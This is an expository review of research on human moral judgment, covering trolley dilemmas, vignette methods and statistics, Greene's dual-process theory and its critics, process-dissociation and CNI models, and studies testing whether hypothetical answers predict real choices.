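# How People Make Moral Judgments: Intuition, Reasoning and Cultural Variation

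## How moral judgments are studied

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, a person or a practice is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Moral psychology studies how people make these judgments. Psychologists run most of the experiments, but philosophers, anthropologists and neuroscientists work on the same questions, and many of the test cases come from philosophy.

Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, distinguish four kinds of moral verdict: simple evaluations (that was bad) and judgments about norms (that isn't allowed), wrongness and blame. People make evaluations fastest. Blame is more complex because it depends on what the agent knew and intended as well as on what happened. Two experimenters can therefore tell the same story and get different answers if one asks how wrong the act was and the other asks how much blame the agent deserves.

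A moral intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, stepwise thinking that leads to a moral verdict or defends one. Someone who hears that a man kicked a dog and at once thinks "that's wrong" has had an intuition. Someone who lists the people hurt by a friend's tax fraud, weighs that harm against a promise to keep quiet, and then decides to report the fraud has reasoned. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Haidt (2001) argues that both are ways of processing information, which differ in speed, effort and how much of the process the person can observe, and that the distinction should not be read as one between emotion and thought.

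It is hard to tell from the outside whether people reason their way to a moral judgment or find reasons for one they have already made. Elliot Turiel and colleagues asked young adults about abortion and found that those who believed life begins at conception generally opposed it. The researchers took this belief to be a reason for the judgment. Haidt replied that the correlation would fit just as well if a gut feeling against abortion came first and the belief about conception followed to support it. Interviews can't settle which came first, but an experiment has a better chance because the researcher can change one thing and see whether the judgment changes.

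This research concerns what people judge, not what is right. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes a normative sense of "morality", what is good or bad, from a descriptive sense, what people consider good or bad. If nine people in ten call an act wrong, that is a descriptive fact, and the tenth person may still be correct. Haidt presents his theory, that reasoning rarely causes moral judgment directly, as purely descriptive. He adds that following intuitions often has poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

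Philosophers disagree about whether descriptive findings can bear on ethics at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, some believe they can derive moral principles without appealing to human psychology, while others, in a tradition that goes back at least to Aristotle, treat ethics as the study of human flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) describes a narrower way for findings to bear on ethics. Philosophers often test a theory against people's responses to imagined cases, and if those responses change with the order of the cases, philosophers have reason to trust them less. An experiment can show which factors affect the responses, but deciding whether those factors are morally relevant takes philosophical argument.

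Researchers have changed their views on the role of reasoning more than once. Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that children begin by obeying authority and move toward rules they hold as their own. Lawrence Kohlberg extended the idea to adults by interviewing them about dilemmas, the best known of which concerns Heinz, a man who must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop for a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted people by how they argued into three broad levels: preconventional (reward and punishment), conventional (rules imposed from outside) and postconventional (personal moral reasoning). He thought feelings could play a part but that reasoning made the decision. In 2001 Haidt argued that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that the reasons usually come afterwards. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and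 colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas, to study the role of emotion. Malle and Robbins call this shift a revolution, but they report that over the past decade several researchers have cast doubt on its evidence and produced new evidence for the role of reasoning.

### The switch case and the footbridge case

Greene's dilemmas are of a type that began in moral philosophy. Philippa Foot imagined a runaway trolley whose driver can steer it away from five workmen and onto one. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) then described the two versions that psychologists have used ever since.

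In the switch case, you are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. Its brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. You are next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where there is one workman who cannot get away either. Throwing the switch would kill him and save the five, who will otherwise die.

In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over a trolley track. An out-of-control trolley is heading toward five workmen beyond the bridge. Only a very heavy weight dropped in front of the trolley will stop it, and the only one available is a very large man leaning over the railing beside you. If you push him, he falls onto the track and dies, and his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five.

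Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong. Her survey was informal, but Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* reports that experiments with ordinary participants have since produced the same split.

In both cases one person dies and five are saved, so philosophers have looked for another difference. One proposal is that the man on the bridge is used as a means, since the plan fails without his body, whereas the workman's death is a side effect, because the five would be safe even if he weren't on the side track. Thomson objected with a third story, the loop case, in which the side track curves back to the main line and only the workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five. He is now a means too, but she still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. She argued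 instead that the bystander redirects an existing threat by a step that in itself wrongs nobody, while toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

Psychologists instead want to know which details of the story change people's answers. The pair is useful to them because the number of deaths is the same in both cases. But it is imprecise because the cases differ in several ways at once. Besides the difference between means and side effects, one case involves touching the victim and the other involves a lever.

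Cases of this kind, in which harming one person would save several others, are called sacrificial dilemmas. Researchers call approval of the harm a utilitarian response and rejection of it a deontological response, after two families of ethical theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Deontology holds that duties and rights rule out some acts even when those acts would have the better outcome.

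In the experiments, "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe only the answers people give. Greene, who prefers the broader term "consequentialist" to "utilitarian", defines consequentialist answers by how easily a simple principle such as "save more lives" justifies them, whoever gives them. For example, he counts Thomson's verdict on the switch case as characteristically consequentialist, even though her theory rests on rights.

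*Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) gives the fullest argument that a "utilitarian" answer to a dilemma doesn't show that a person accepts utilitarianism. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and allows an emergency to override a rule. A person who would throw the switch may believe only that five deaths are worse than one, whereas a utilitarian also believes that one must always bring about the greatest possible welfare and that a stranger's welfare matters as much as one's own child's. Kahane also points to flaws in the set of dilemmas that Greene's group introduced in 2001, which many later researchers reused. One asks whether it is appropriate to murder an annoying architect, and some researchers counted "yes" as a utilitarian judgment, though no utilitarian would approve. In others, the killing also saves the participant's own life, so self-interest alone can produce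 the "utilitarian" answer.

The labels do have some basis, however. Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel surveyed 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and found that self-identified consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did, according to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas. But a link between theory and answers among people who hold a theory doesn't mean that one can infer a theory from the answers of people who have never held one.

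### How a vignette study works

Most of the evidence on moral judgment comes from studies in which participants read and rate short written cases called vignettes, such as trolley cases.

Suppose a researcher suspects that people judge petty dishonesty more harshly when it benefits a friend. She writes a story in which a shop assistant deliberately undercharges a customer by ten dollars. In one version the customer is the assistant's friend, and in the other the customer is a stranger who looks short of money. The rest of the wording is the same. She recruits 200 people, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to each version. They rate how wrong the act was from 1 (not at all wrong) to 9 (extremely wrong), and she compares the two groups' mean ratings.

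Random assignment spreads participants' differences across both groups by chance, including how strict they are, whether they have worked in shops, and what mood they are in. If the means differ by more than chance would readily produce, the change in the story caused the difference.

Strictly, that conclusion applies only to these two texts, and small features of a text can matter. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 published dilemmas to control their word count, style of expression and question format, because earlier work had shown that each of these influences people's answers. In the shop example, the stranger's version mentions poverty and the friend's doesn't, so the researcher can't yet tell whether friendship or need changed the ratings. She would need a third version, with a stranger who has plenty of money.

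The choice of participants also matters. Most participants in psychology studies come from societies that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Barrett notes that biases persist in which communities researchers study, so results from WEIRD samples may not apply to people elsewhere.

### Effect sizes and evidence

Suppose the friend version gets a mean rating of 6.0 and the stranger version 4.4. Whether a gap of 1.6 points is big depends on how much people's ratings vary anyway. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from its group's mean. Cohen's d divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 in both groups,

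d = (6.0 − 4.4) / 2 = 0.8.

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.8 is large. Because d has no units, researchers can compare a study that used a 9-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale. Even with a large effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that about 79 percent of the friend group rate the act as more wrong than the average member of the stranger group. With a d of 0.2 the figure is 58 percent, and with no effect it is 50 percent.

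A second team repeats the study with another 200 people and finds a gap of only 0.4 points, a d of 0.2. The standard test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two versions made no difference, which here is about 16 percent of the time. Researchers normally call a result statistically significant when this figure, the p-value, is below 5 percent, so the second result is not significant. This is only weak evidence that there is no effect, since a small but real effect would often give a nonsignificant result too.

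A Bayes factor addresses this problem by measuring how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The second team's data are about 3,000 times more probable if the true effect is zero than if it is 0.8, but about 2.7 times more probable if the true effect is 0.2 than if it is zero. The data therefore nearly rule out the large effect but are compatible with the small one. Interpreting a Bayes factor requires knowing which alternative the researchers tested. In practice, they usually spread the alternative over a range of possible effect sizes.

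A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies of the same question and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The two shop studies are equally precise, so they would average to a d of 0.5. This method works well if the available studies are a fair sample of all the studies that were run, but often they are not. Significant results tend to be published while null results go unpublished, a pattern called publication bias.

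Publishing only significant results can severely distort estimates of an effect. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and many teams each test it with 25 people per group. A result in the expected direction will then reach significance only if the observed d is above roughly 0.57. If journals print only those results, every published estimate will be at least nearly three times the true effect, and a meta-analysis of the published studies will produce an inflated average that looks very precise.

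Registered reports prevent a study's result from deciding whether it is published, because the journal reviews the methods and planned analysis and accepts the study before the data exist. Advance review also helps when researchers repeat older work. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published findings using protocols that reviewers had checked beforehand, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 (54 percent) gave a significant effect in the original direction. Each finding was tested in about half of the 125 samples, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the other 13 results.

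## Two processes in judgments about harming one to save many

Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known psychological explanation of why most people approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man off the footbridge. According to Greene, the thought of pushing the man triggers a quick, automatic emotional response against the act. A slower, effortful process, which psychologists call controlled, weighs the outcomes and favors saving the five. The two conflict, and the emotional response usually determines the judgment. The thought of throwing a switch triggers a much weaker emotional response, so most people judge by the outcomes.

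In *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, Bammel (2024) describes how Greene compares the two processes to a camera's automatic and manual modes. The automatic mode quickly takes decent pictures in most situations, while the manual mode is slower but does better in some. In Greene's view, the automatic process can operate without the controlled one, but not the reverse. Greene has used the theory to argue against deontological ethics, but the theory concerns only how people reach their verdicts.

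*On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) separates two claims within the theory, that automatic processing produces deontological judgments and that controlled processing produces utilitarian ones. Either could be true without the other. For example, emotion could make people refuse to push even if the people who approve haven't reasoned carefully.

### Brain scans, brain damage and personal force

*An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* reports two experiments by Greene's group, each with nine undergraduates. In a scanner, participants read 60 dilemmas and judged a proposed action in each "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers divided the moral ones into personal and impersonal. A dilemma counted as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and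 did more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the man and taking one person's organs to save five others are personal by this definition. Throwing the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet are impersonal.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods, although the result for one of these areas did not replicate in the second experiment. The researchers had also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because they had to overcome their emotional response. In the second experiment, as predicted, approvals took longer than rejections in personal dilemmas, and response times did not differ significantly in the others.

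The scans are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a single brain area takes part in many activities. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the theory, note that the supposedly emotional areas belong to the default mode network. This network is also active when people's minds wander. One study linked its activity to how much detail people were holding in mind rather than to the emotional tone of their thoughts. The experiments also compared different kinds of dilemma, so they can't show that people who approved of pushing the man thought differently from people who refused.

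In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues compared people's answers to difficult personal dilemmas. When people approved of harming one person to save many, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. According to Quinlan and Cohen, however, they also had more activity in an area associated with emotion, and Greene's group conceded that utilitarian judgment cannot be linked to cognition alone.

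Patients with brain damage provide better evidence about causes. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave dilemmas adapted from Greene's to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that contributes to social emotion. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, says that the patients gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as comparison participants in high-conflict personal dilemmas, where the harm has a clear utilitarian rationale and ordinary people disagree. He attributes this to the loss of the emotional response that would otherwise oppose the weighing of outcomes.

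The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza objected that the damage included a frontal region that Greene's group had tied to utilitarian judgment, so the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers. Greene replied that the patients still had a more lateral area, and that this area does the utilitarian reasoning. His critics answered that his own scans had not shown this. The study had only six patients, but two other studies of people with emotion-related neurological deficits also found more utilitarian answers. Together these studies support the claim that emotion contributes to refusals, but they provide much less evidence about whether approval takes effort.

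Attempts to change healthy people's emotions have given mixed results. Greene cites an experiment in which a positive mood made utilitarian answers more common, as one would expect if the mood counteracted a negative reaction to the harm. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012) reports the opposite for the crying baby dilemma, in which a parent must decide whether to smother a baby whose cries would lead enemy soldiers to kill everyone in hiding. In the control group, 18 of 45 people gave the utilitarian answer, compared with 9 of the 45 who had first rated pleasant stimuli.

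Greene's group regarded the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas as provisional, and in 2009 they published a more exact account of what triggers the emotional response. They gave each group of participants a different version of the footbridge case. About three in ten approved of pushing the man by hand, and about as many approved of pushing him with a pole, so touching him made little difference. About six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, whether the agent stood near him or far away. The researchers concluded that the response depends on personal force, meaning that the force applied to the victim comes from the agent's own muscles.

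Personal force mattered only when the agent intended the harm as a means. In another version, the agent has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and will knock a bystander to his death on the way. About eight in ten approved, even though the agent's body supplies the force, because the death is a side effect. Psychologists have since repeated the personal-force experiment in 45 countries. But as Greene himself points out, finding what puts people off pushing doesn't show that two processes are at work. One system that weighed both personal force and the number of lives could produce the same answers.

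### Response times and mental effort

The response-time result from 2001 turned out to be an error. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the data dilemma by dilemma and found that a few cases had produced the whole effect. In these cases, which resembled the murder of the annoying architect, the harm had no good justification and fewer than 5 percent of participants approved. Participants rejected these harms quickly, which lowered the average time for rejections. Without these cases, approvals took no longer than rejections.

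Greene accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his interpretation, but argued that his theory no longer depended on those data. His colleague Liane Young had already found the same problem, and her discovery helped prompt a new experiment. *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007) describes this experiment, in which participants answered high-conflict dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and pressed a key whenever a 5 appeared. A second task of this kind is called a cognitive load because it uses up attention that controlled thinking needs.

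Cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, put the delay at about three quarters of a second. But participants under load gave utilitarian answers as often as those without it. Kahane counts this against Greene's theory, because blocking the process that produces an answer should make that answer less common. Quinlan and Cohen note that Greene's group had predicted slower utilitarian answers, fewer of them, or both, so either result would have supported the theory.

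Greene still had to explain why utilitarian answers didn't take longer when there was no load. He split the participants into those who often gave utilitarian answers and those who seldom did. Without load, utilitarian answers were slower than other answers in the group that seldom gave them, as he had originally claimed, but faster in the group that often did. Load affected both groups as he predicted. He suggested that an additional process speeds up utilitarian answers in people who favor them, but he left the idea for later research.

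Larger studies have not found that cognitive load or time pressure makes utilitarian answers less common. In Tinghög and colleagues' *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 percent of the dilemmas and the delayed group to 45.3 percent. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction. In a separate experiment with 311 people, cognitive load had no significant effect either.

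Some smaller studies did find effects of cognitive load, but they were inconsistent. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that a heavier load reduced approval of killing one person to save five but not of killing one to save 500. Gawronski and Beer pointed out that the number saved affected approval only under load or time pressure. If comparing the numbers takes effort, the difference between five and 500 should have mattered at least as much to people who were under neither.

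Zheng and colleagues found that cognitive load can make utilitarian answers more common. Students memorized a simple or complex pattern of dots while they answered four kinds of dilemma. In the usual versions, where saving more people meant acting, those with the complex pattern gave utilitarian answers 71 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those with the simple pattern. In other versions, a friend was about to sacrifice one person to save five, and the participant could stop the friend. Letting the friend go ahead counted as the utilitarian answer, and load made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that load interrupts people's thinking about their responsibility for a death they would cause. The analysis included only 97 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

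Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of events more directly by asking people to answer each dilemma twice, first quickly with whatever came to mind and then again after thinking about it. If utilitarian answers come from correcting an emotional response, most people who end with one should have begun with a deontological answer. By Quinlan and Cohen's account, only about 11 percent of the pairs of answers changed from deontological to utilitarian. About 74 percent were utilitarian both times and 10 percent deontological both times, which leaves about 5 percent that changed the other way. Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5 percent had been utilitarian from the start.

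A defender of Greene can reply that these dilemmas were mild. About 85 percent of the final answers were utilitarian, which suggests that the dilemmas provoked far less resistance than the footbridge case does. On Greene's theory, deliberation has little to correct when the emotional response is weak. This reply defends the claim about emotion, but it does not explain how people reached utilitarian answers so quickly if such answers depend on slow, controlled thinking.

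De Neys and his colleagues proposed instead that both answers can arise as intuitions. In this hybrid model, a person's first answer follows the stronger intuition, and the person is more likely to change it after reflection when the two are close in strength. The experiments in *Dual processes and moral conflict* fit this view, because people who refused the sacrifice remained sensitive to the conflict even under load. Load can also push answers either way in this model, depending on which intuition is stronger. This helps the model fit the mixed results above, but makes it hard to test unless researchers measure the strength of the intuitions separately.

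Kahane also questions what the controlled process does when it operates. People can approve of a sacrifice without accepting utilitarianism, and most of those who approve of pushing the man say it is permissible but not required. Kahane argues that the extra effort comes from reaching a counterintuitive conclusion, whether utilitarian or deontological. He cites a brain-scanning study by his own group, in which counterintuitive judgments of both types had similar neural correlates.

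### Measuring the two tendencies separately

A person who refuses to harm one person to save many may have a strong aversion to harming people or may care little how many people die. The answer to a standard dilemma doesn't show which. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to estimate aversion to harm and concern for the number of deaths separately.

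The method compares two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people, the harm leads to a better outcome. A person who weighs outcomes will accept the harm, and a person who follows a rule against harm will reject it. In a congruent dilemma, such as whether to push the man to save an empty cart, the harm leads to a worse outcome, so both people will reject it.

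Let U be the probability that the weighing of outcomes decides a person's answer. Let D be the probability that the rule against harm decides it when outcomes do not. In a congruent dilemma, either one leads to rejection. In an incongruent dilemma, only the rule does. So

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and the second line then gives D:

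U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 85 percent of congruent dilemmas and 60 percent of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and D = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A second person, who rejects the harm in 65 percent of congruent dilemmas and 60 percent of incongruent ones, has a U of 0.05 and a D of about 0.63. In standard dilemmas both people would give utilitarian answers 40 percent of the time, although outcomes hardly affect the second person's answers.

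The method is still flawed because rejecting the harm means doing nothing in all of these dilemmas, so a person who is simply reluctant to act will get a high D. To correct this, Gawronski and colleagues (2017) developed the CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction. Alongside dilemmas in which a norm forbids action, they included ones in which a norm requires it, such as a duty to help someone in danger. They also varied whether acting would do more good than harm.

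The model is a tree with three branching points. With probability C, consequences decide the answer. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Following the branches gives the probability of doing nothing in each of the four kinds of dilemma:

| | Benefits of acting exceed costs | Costs of acting exceed benefits |
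|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| Norm requires acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |

If C is 0.25, N is 0.40 and I is 0.60, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.82 in the top row and 0.27 and 0.52 in the bottom row. In both rows, the right-hand probability is larger by exactly C. Therefore, no values of C, N and I would fit the data if consequences affected people's answers more when a norm forbade action than when one required it.

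The top row covers the dilemmas that process dissociation uses. In these dilemmas, U equals C, and D combines N and I. The person in this example would have a D of 0.76, much of which comes from a general preference for doing nothing.

Studies of cognitive load give different results with the two methods. Zheng and colleagues report that memorizing digits lowered U in a process-dissociation study, as Greene would predict, but that load in a CNI study changed only the preference for inaction, not C. Reluctance to act cannot explain this difference, because U and C are the same quantity in the dilemmas that both methods use.

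### Quinlan and Cohen's critique

Quinlan and Cohen argue that neither method can support Greene's theory, because researchers must assume much of the theory to use either one. They identify three assumptions. The exclusivity assumption is that people reach their answers only by consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning, never by guessing or by asking what a virtuous person would do. The prescriptive assumption is that each kind of reasoning always favors the same answer. The infallibility assumption is that people carry out their reasoning without mistakes.

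Suppose half of the participants in a study would throw the switch. Researchers would usually call half of the answers utilitarian and half deontological. But the same split could occur if everyone were guessing, or if everyone were trying to save the most lives and making a mistake half the time.

The objection about guessing is a serious one for process dissociation. Someone who answers at random will reject about half the harms in both kinds of dilemma, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.50, so guessing is scored as a moderate aversion to harm. The CNI model handles guessing better, since the same answers give values of 0 for C and N and 0.50 for I. But it still doesn't measure virtue or other kinds of reasoning separately.

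Mistakes cause a similar problem. Imagine someone who always tries to bring about the best outcome but gets it wrong a fifth of the time. She rejects 80 percent of congruent harms and 20 percent of incongruent ones, so her U is 0.60 and her D is 0.50, although she gives no weight to any rule. In the CNI model, her C would be 0.60, her N 0 and her I 0.50. That C understates how often she thinks about consequences, but the N is correct. Quinlan and Cohen are therefore right that the CNI model can't distinguish a mistake from a failure to consider outcomes, but random mistakes like hers would not raise N for someone who gives no weight to moral rules. Mistakes that were more common for some norms than for others could still distort the estimates.

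The prescriptive assumption is partly a matter of definition. Because Greene's labels describe only the answers, researchers can test separately whether utilitarian answers take more effort. In the digit experiment, load could have slowed both kinds of answer equally, but it did not. The assumption causes more trouble when researchers treat U or C as a measure of how someone reasoned. A person who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley may refuse to push him because of the likely outcome, but the methods would count that refusal as evidence that the person was following a rule or was reluctant to act.

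Quinlan and Cohen also call the theory unfalsifiable, while arguing that behavioral findings contradict it. The same claim can't be both unfalsifiable and contradicted by evidence. Greene's original claim about response times was falsifiable, and McGuire's reanalysis removed the evidence for it. The charge of unfalsifiability fits the later theory better, because it doesn't specify how strong an emotional response a given dilemma should provoke or how the two processes compete. A researcher can therefore explain any failed prediction by saying that the dilemma didn't provoke enough emotion. Quinlan and Cohen make a similar complaint about Fiery Cushman's alternative, in which one system learns the value of actions and the other learns the value of outcomes.

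Quinlan and Cohen propose psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop and which has only one process. A person compares how much the lives on each side seem to be worth, gathering evidence until one option is clearly ahead, and takes longer and makes more mistakes when the values are close. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90 percent of the variance in experimental data on choices and response times. They explain the footbridge case by a bias toward doing nothing, which makes people demand more evidence before they push. This describes the difference between the two trolley cases precisely, but it doesn't explain why the bias appears when someone has to push and mostly disappears when he can use a switch. Greene's explanation is that pushing provokes an emotional response, and his best evidence is the brain-damaged patients.

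## Whether sacrificial dilemmas predict real choices

Researchers use people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas to study the mental processes behind moral judgment, predict what people would do if the choice were real, and measure how utilitarian their moral outlook is. Evidence for one of these uses may not support the others. Someone who approves of throwing the switch in a fictional case might not throw a real one, and might not care much about strangers' welfare.

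### Realism

Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued in 2014 that sacrificial dilemmas have little external validity, meaning that findings about them may not hold elsewhere. People often find the dilemmas amusing rather than sobering. The dilemmas also rarely resemble the moral problems that people encounter, and may not engage the same mental processes. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how closely a study's conditions match the situations it is supposed to explain. Critics cited in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* add that the dilemmas leave out uncertainty. In the footbridge story, the man's body is certain to stop the trolley, but nobody on a real bridge could be sure of that.

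Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas in which the agent kills one person to save five. Some students read the usual story first, and others saw only the questions, which summed up each dilemma in a sentence. Reading the story made students more willing to carry out the sacrifice, partly because it made the act seem more plausible, but it did not change how appropriate they thought the act was. So researchers can't use answers to "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" interchangeably.

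Some researchers make the dilemmas more vivid by presenting them in virtual reality. As *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* points out, this lets them show violence that would be unethical to stage in real life. But participants still know that nobody is in danger.

### Harming one person and caring about everyone

In 2015 Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues reported four studies that tested whether people who give utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas also hold other utilitarian views. People who gave more utilitarian answers scored higher on psychopathic traits, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. Utilitarian answers did not correlate with utilitarian views about helping distant strangers or sacrificing one's own interests.

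In 2018 the group published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately. People rate their agreement with nine statements. The four on the instrumental harm subscale measure how far someone accepts harming people as a means to a better outcome. One is that harming an innocent person is right if it is necessary to help several others. The five on the impartial beneficence subscale measure how far someone thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally, even at great cost to oneself. One concerns whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life.

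Among ordinary people, scores on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent of each other. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm, and people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two scores were closely related, as one would expect of people who have thought through a theory that includes both. A standard dilemma measures only instrumental harm, so it can't distinguish a callous person from someone who would push the man and also give most of her income to strangers.

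Using process dissociation, Paul Conway and colleagues found that utilitarian judgments also reflect concern for others (cited in Plunkett and Greene, 2019). This is compatible with the evidence linking such judgments to callousness, since weak aversion to harm and strong concern for the number of deaths can lead to the same answer.

### One mouse or five

To test whether people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas predict their behavior, researchers need a sacrificial choice that people believe is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice because they thought the dilemma requires unwilling victims, and humans who had consented would not be unwilling.

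First, 208 students completed ten hypothetical dilemmas online and rated how appropriate each option was. One or two weeks later, they came to the laboratory one at a time. An electroshock machine was wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Fifteen students never came and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

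Of the students who faced real mice, 16 percent let the shock go to the five, while 34 percent of those who read the description said they would. Virtual reality studies had also found that people choose the utilitarian option more often when a dilemma is more lifelike. Bostyn and colleagues see this as a problem for Greene's dual-process theory, since real animals should provoke more emotion and therefore more refusals. But pressing a button resembles throwing the switch, which on Greene's theory provokes little emotional resistance, and seeing five mice about to suffer could be a reason to act.

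The more controversial result was that answers to the ten dilemmas did not significantly predict the real choice. Among the students who only read about the mice, those who rated sacrifices as more appropriate in the dilemmas were more likely to say that they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). Among those who made the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35. Measures of empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not predict the real choice either, although all three correlated weakly with the hypothetical answers. Students who had favored sacrifices in the dilemmas did report less doubt and discomfort about the real choice, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

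Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = .32). The study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could not settle the question. In their reply to the commentaries, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this point about the comparison but maintained that the study had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting a relationship in the real choices as strong as the one in the hypothetical choices.

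The published statistics do not support that much confidence. They imply a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.66 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes both 1 and 2.14. Only about 30 students let the shock go to the five mice, so there was little variation for any measure to predict.

Plunkett and Greene also reanalyzed the data, using the difference between each participant's ratings of the sacrifice and the refusal to measure which option that person preferred. The odds ratio relating this difference to the real choice was 1.56 (p = .077). The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data were about equally likely with or without a relationship. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction discards information, because someone who rates both options highly gets the same score as someone who rates both poorly. This criticism is fair,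 but the original analysis still can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

Another group of commentators, Andrew Colman, Natalie Gold and Briony Pulford, asked whether the students had believed the story, since Stanley Milgram's experiments with fake electric shocks are so well known. Afterwards, the students said they had been 55 percent sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving out the skeptics did not change the results. Colman's group also noted that nobody had asked the students whether pressing the button was right. The experiment compared what people did with their ratings of other cases, so it did not directly test whether people act on their judgment of the case they face.

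### Meals for children in Uganda

Gold, Colman and Pulford had already run an experiment with real consequences and no deception. Children in a Ugandan orphanage were due to receive extra meals, and participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five others, lost a meal. Among British participants, 80 percent clicked the switch, and 91 percent of those given a hypothetical version said they would. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49 and 73 percent. Both groups chose the utilitarian option less often when the choice was real, the opposite of what happened with the mice.

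Bostyn and Roets reply that the two situations differ in important ways. The children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so a participant who clicked the switch took away a benefit rather than inflicting an injury. The children were also on another continent and would lose the meals weeks later, while the mice were in the room. These differences might explain the opposite results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Until one does, researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by assuming that people are generally more utilitarian, or less, when the consequences are real.

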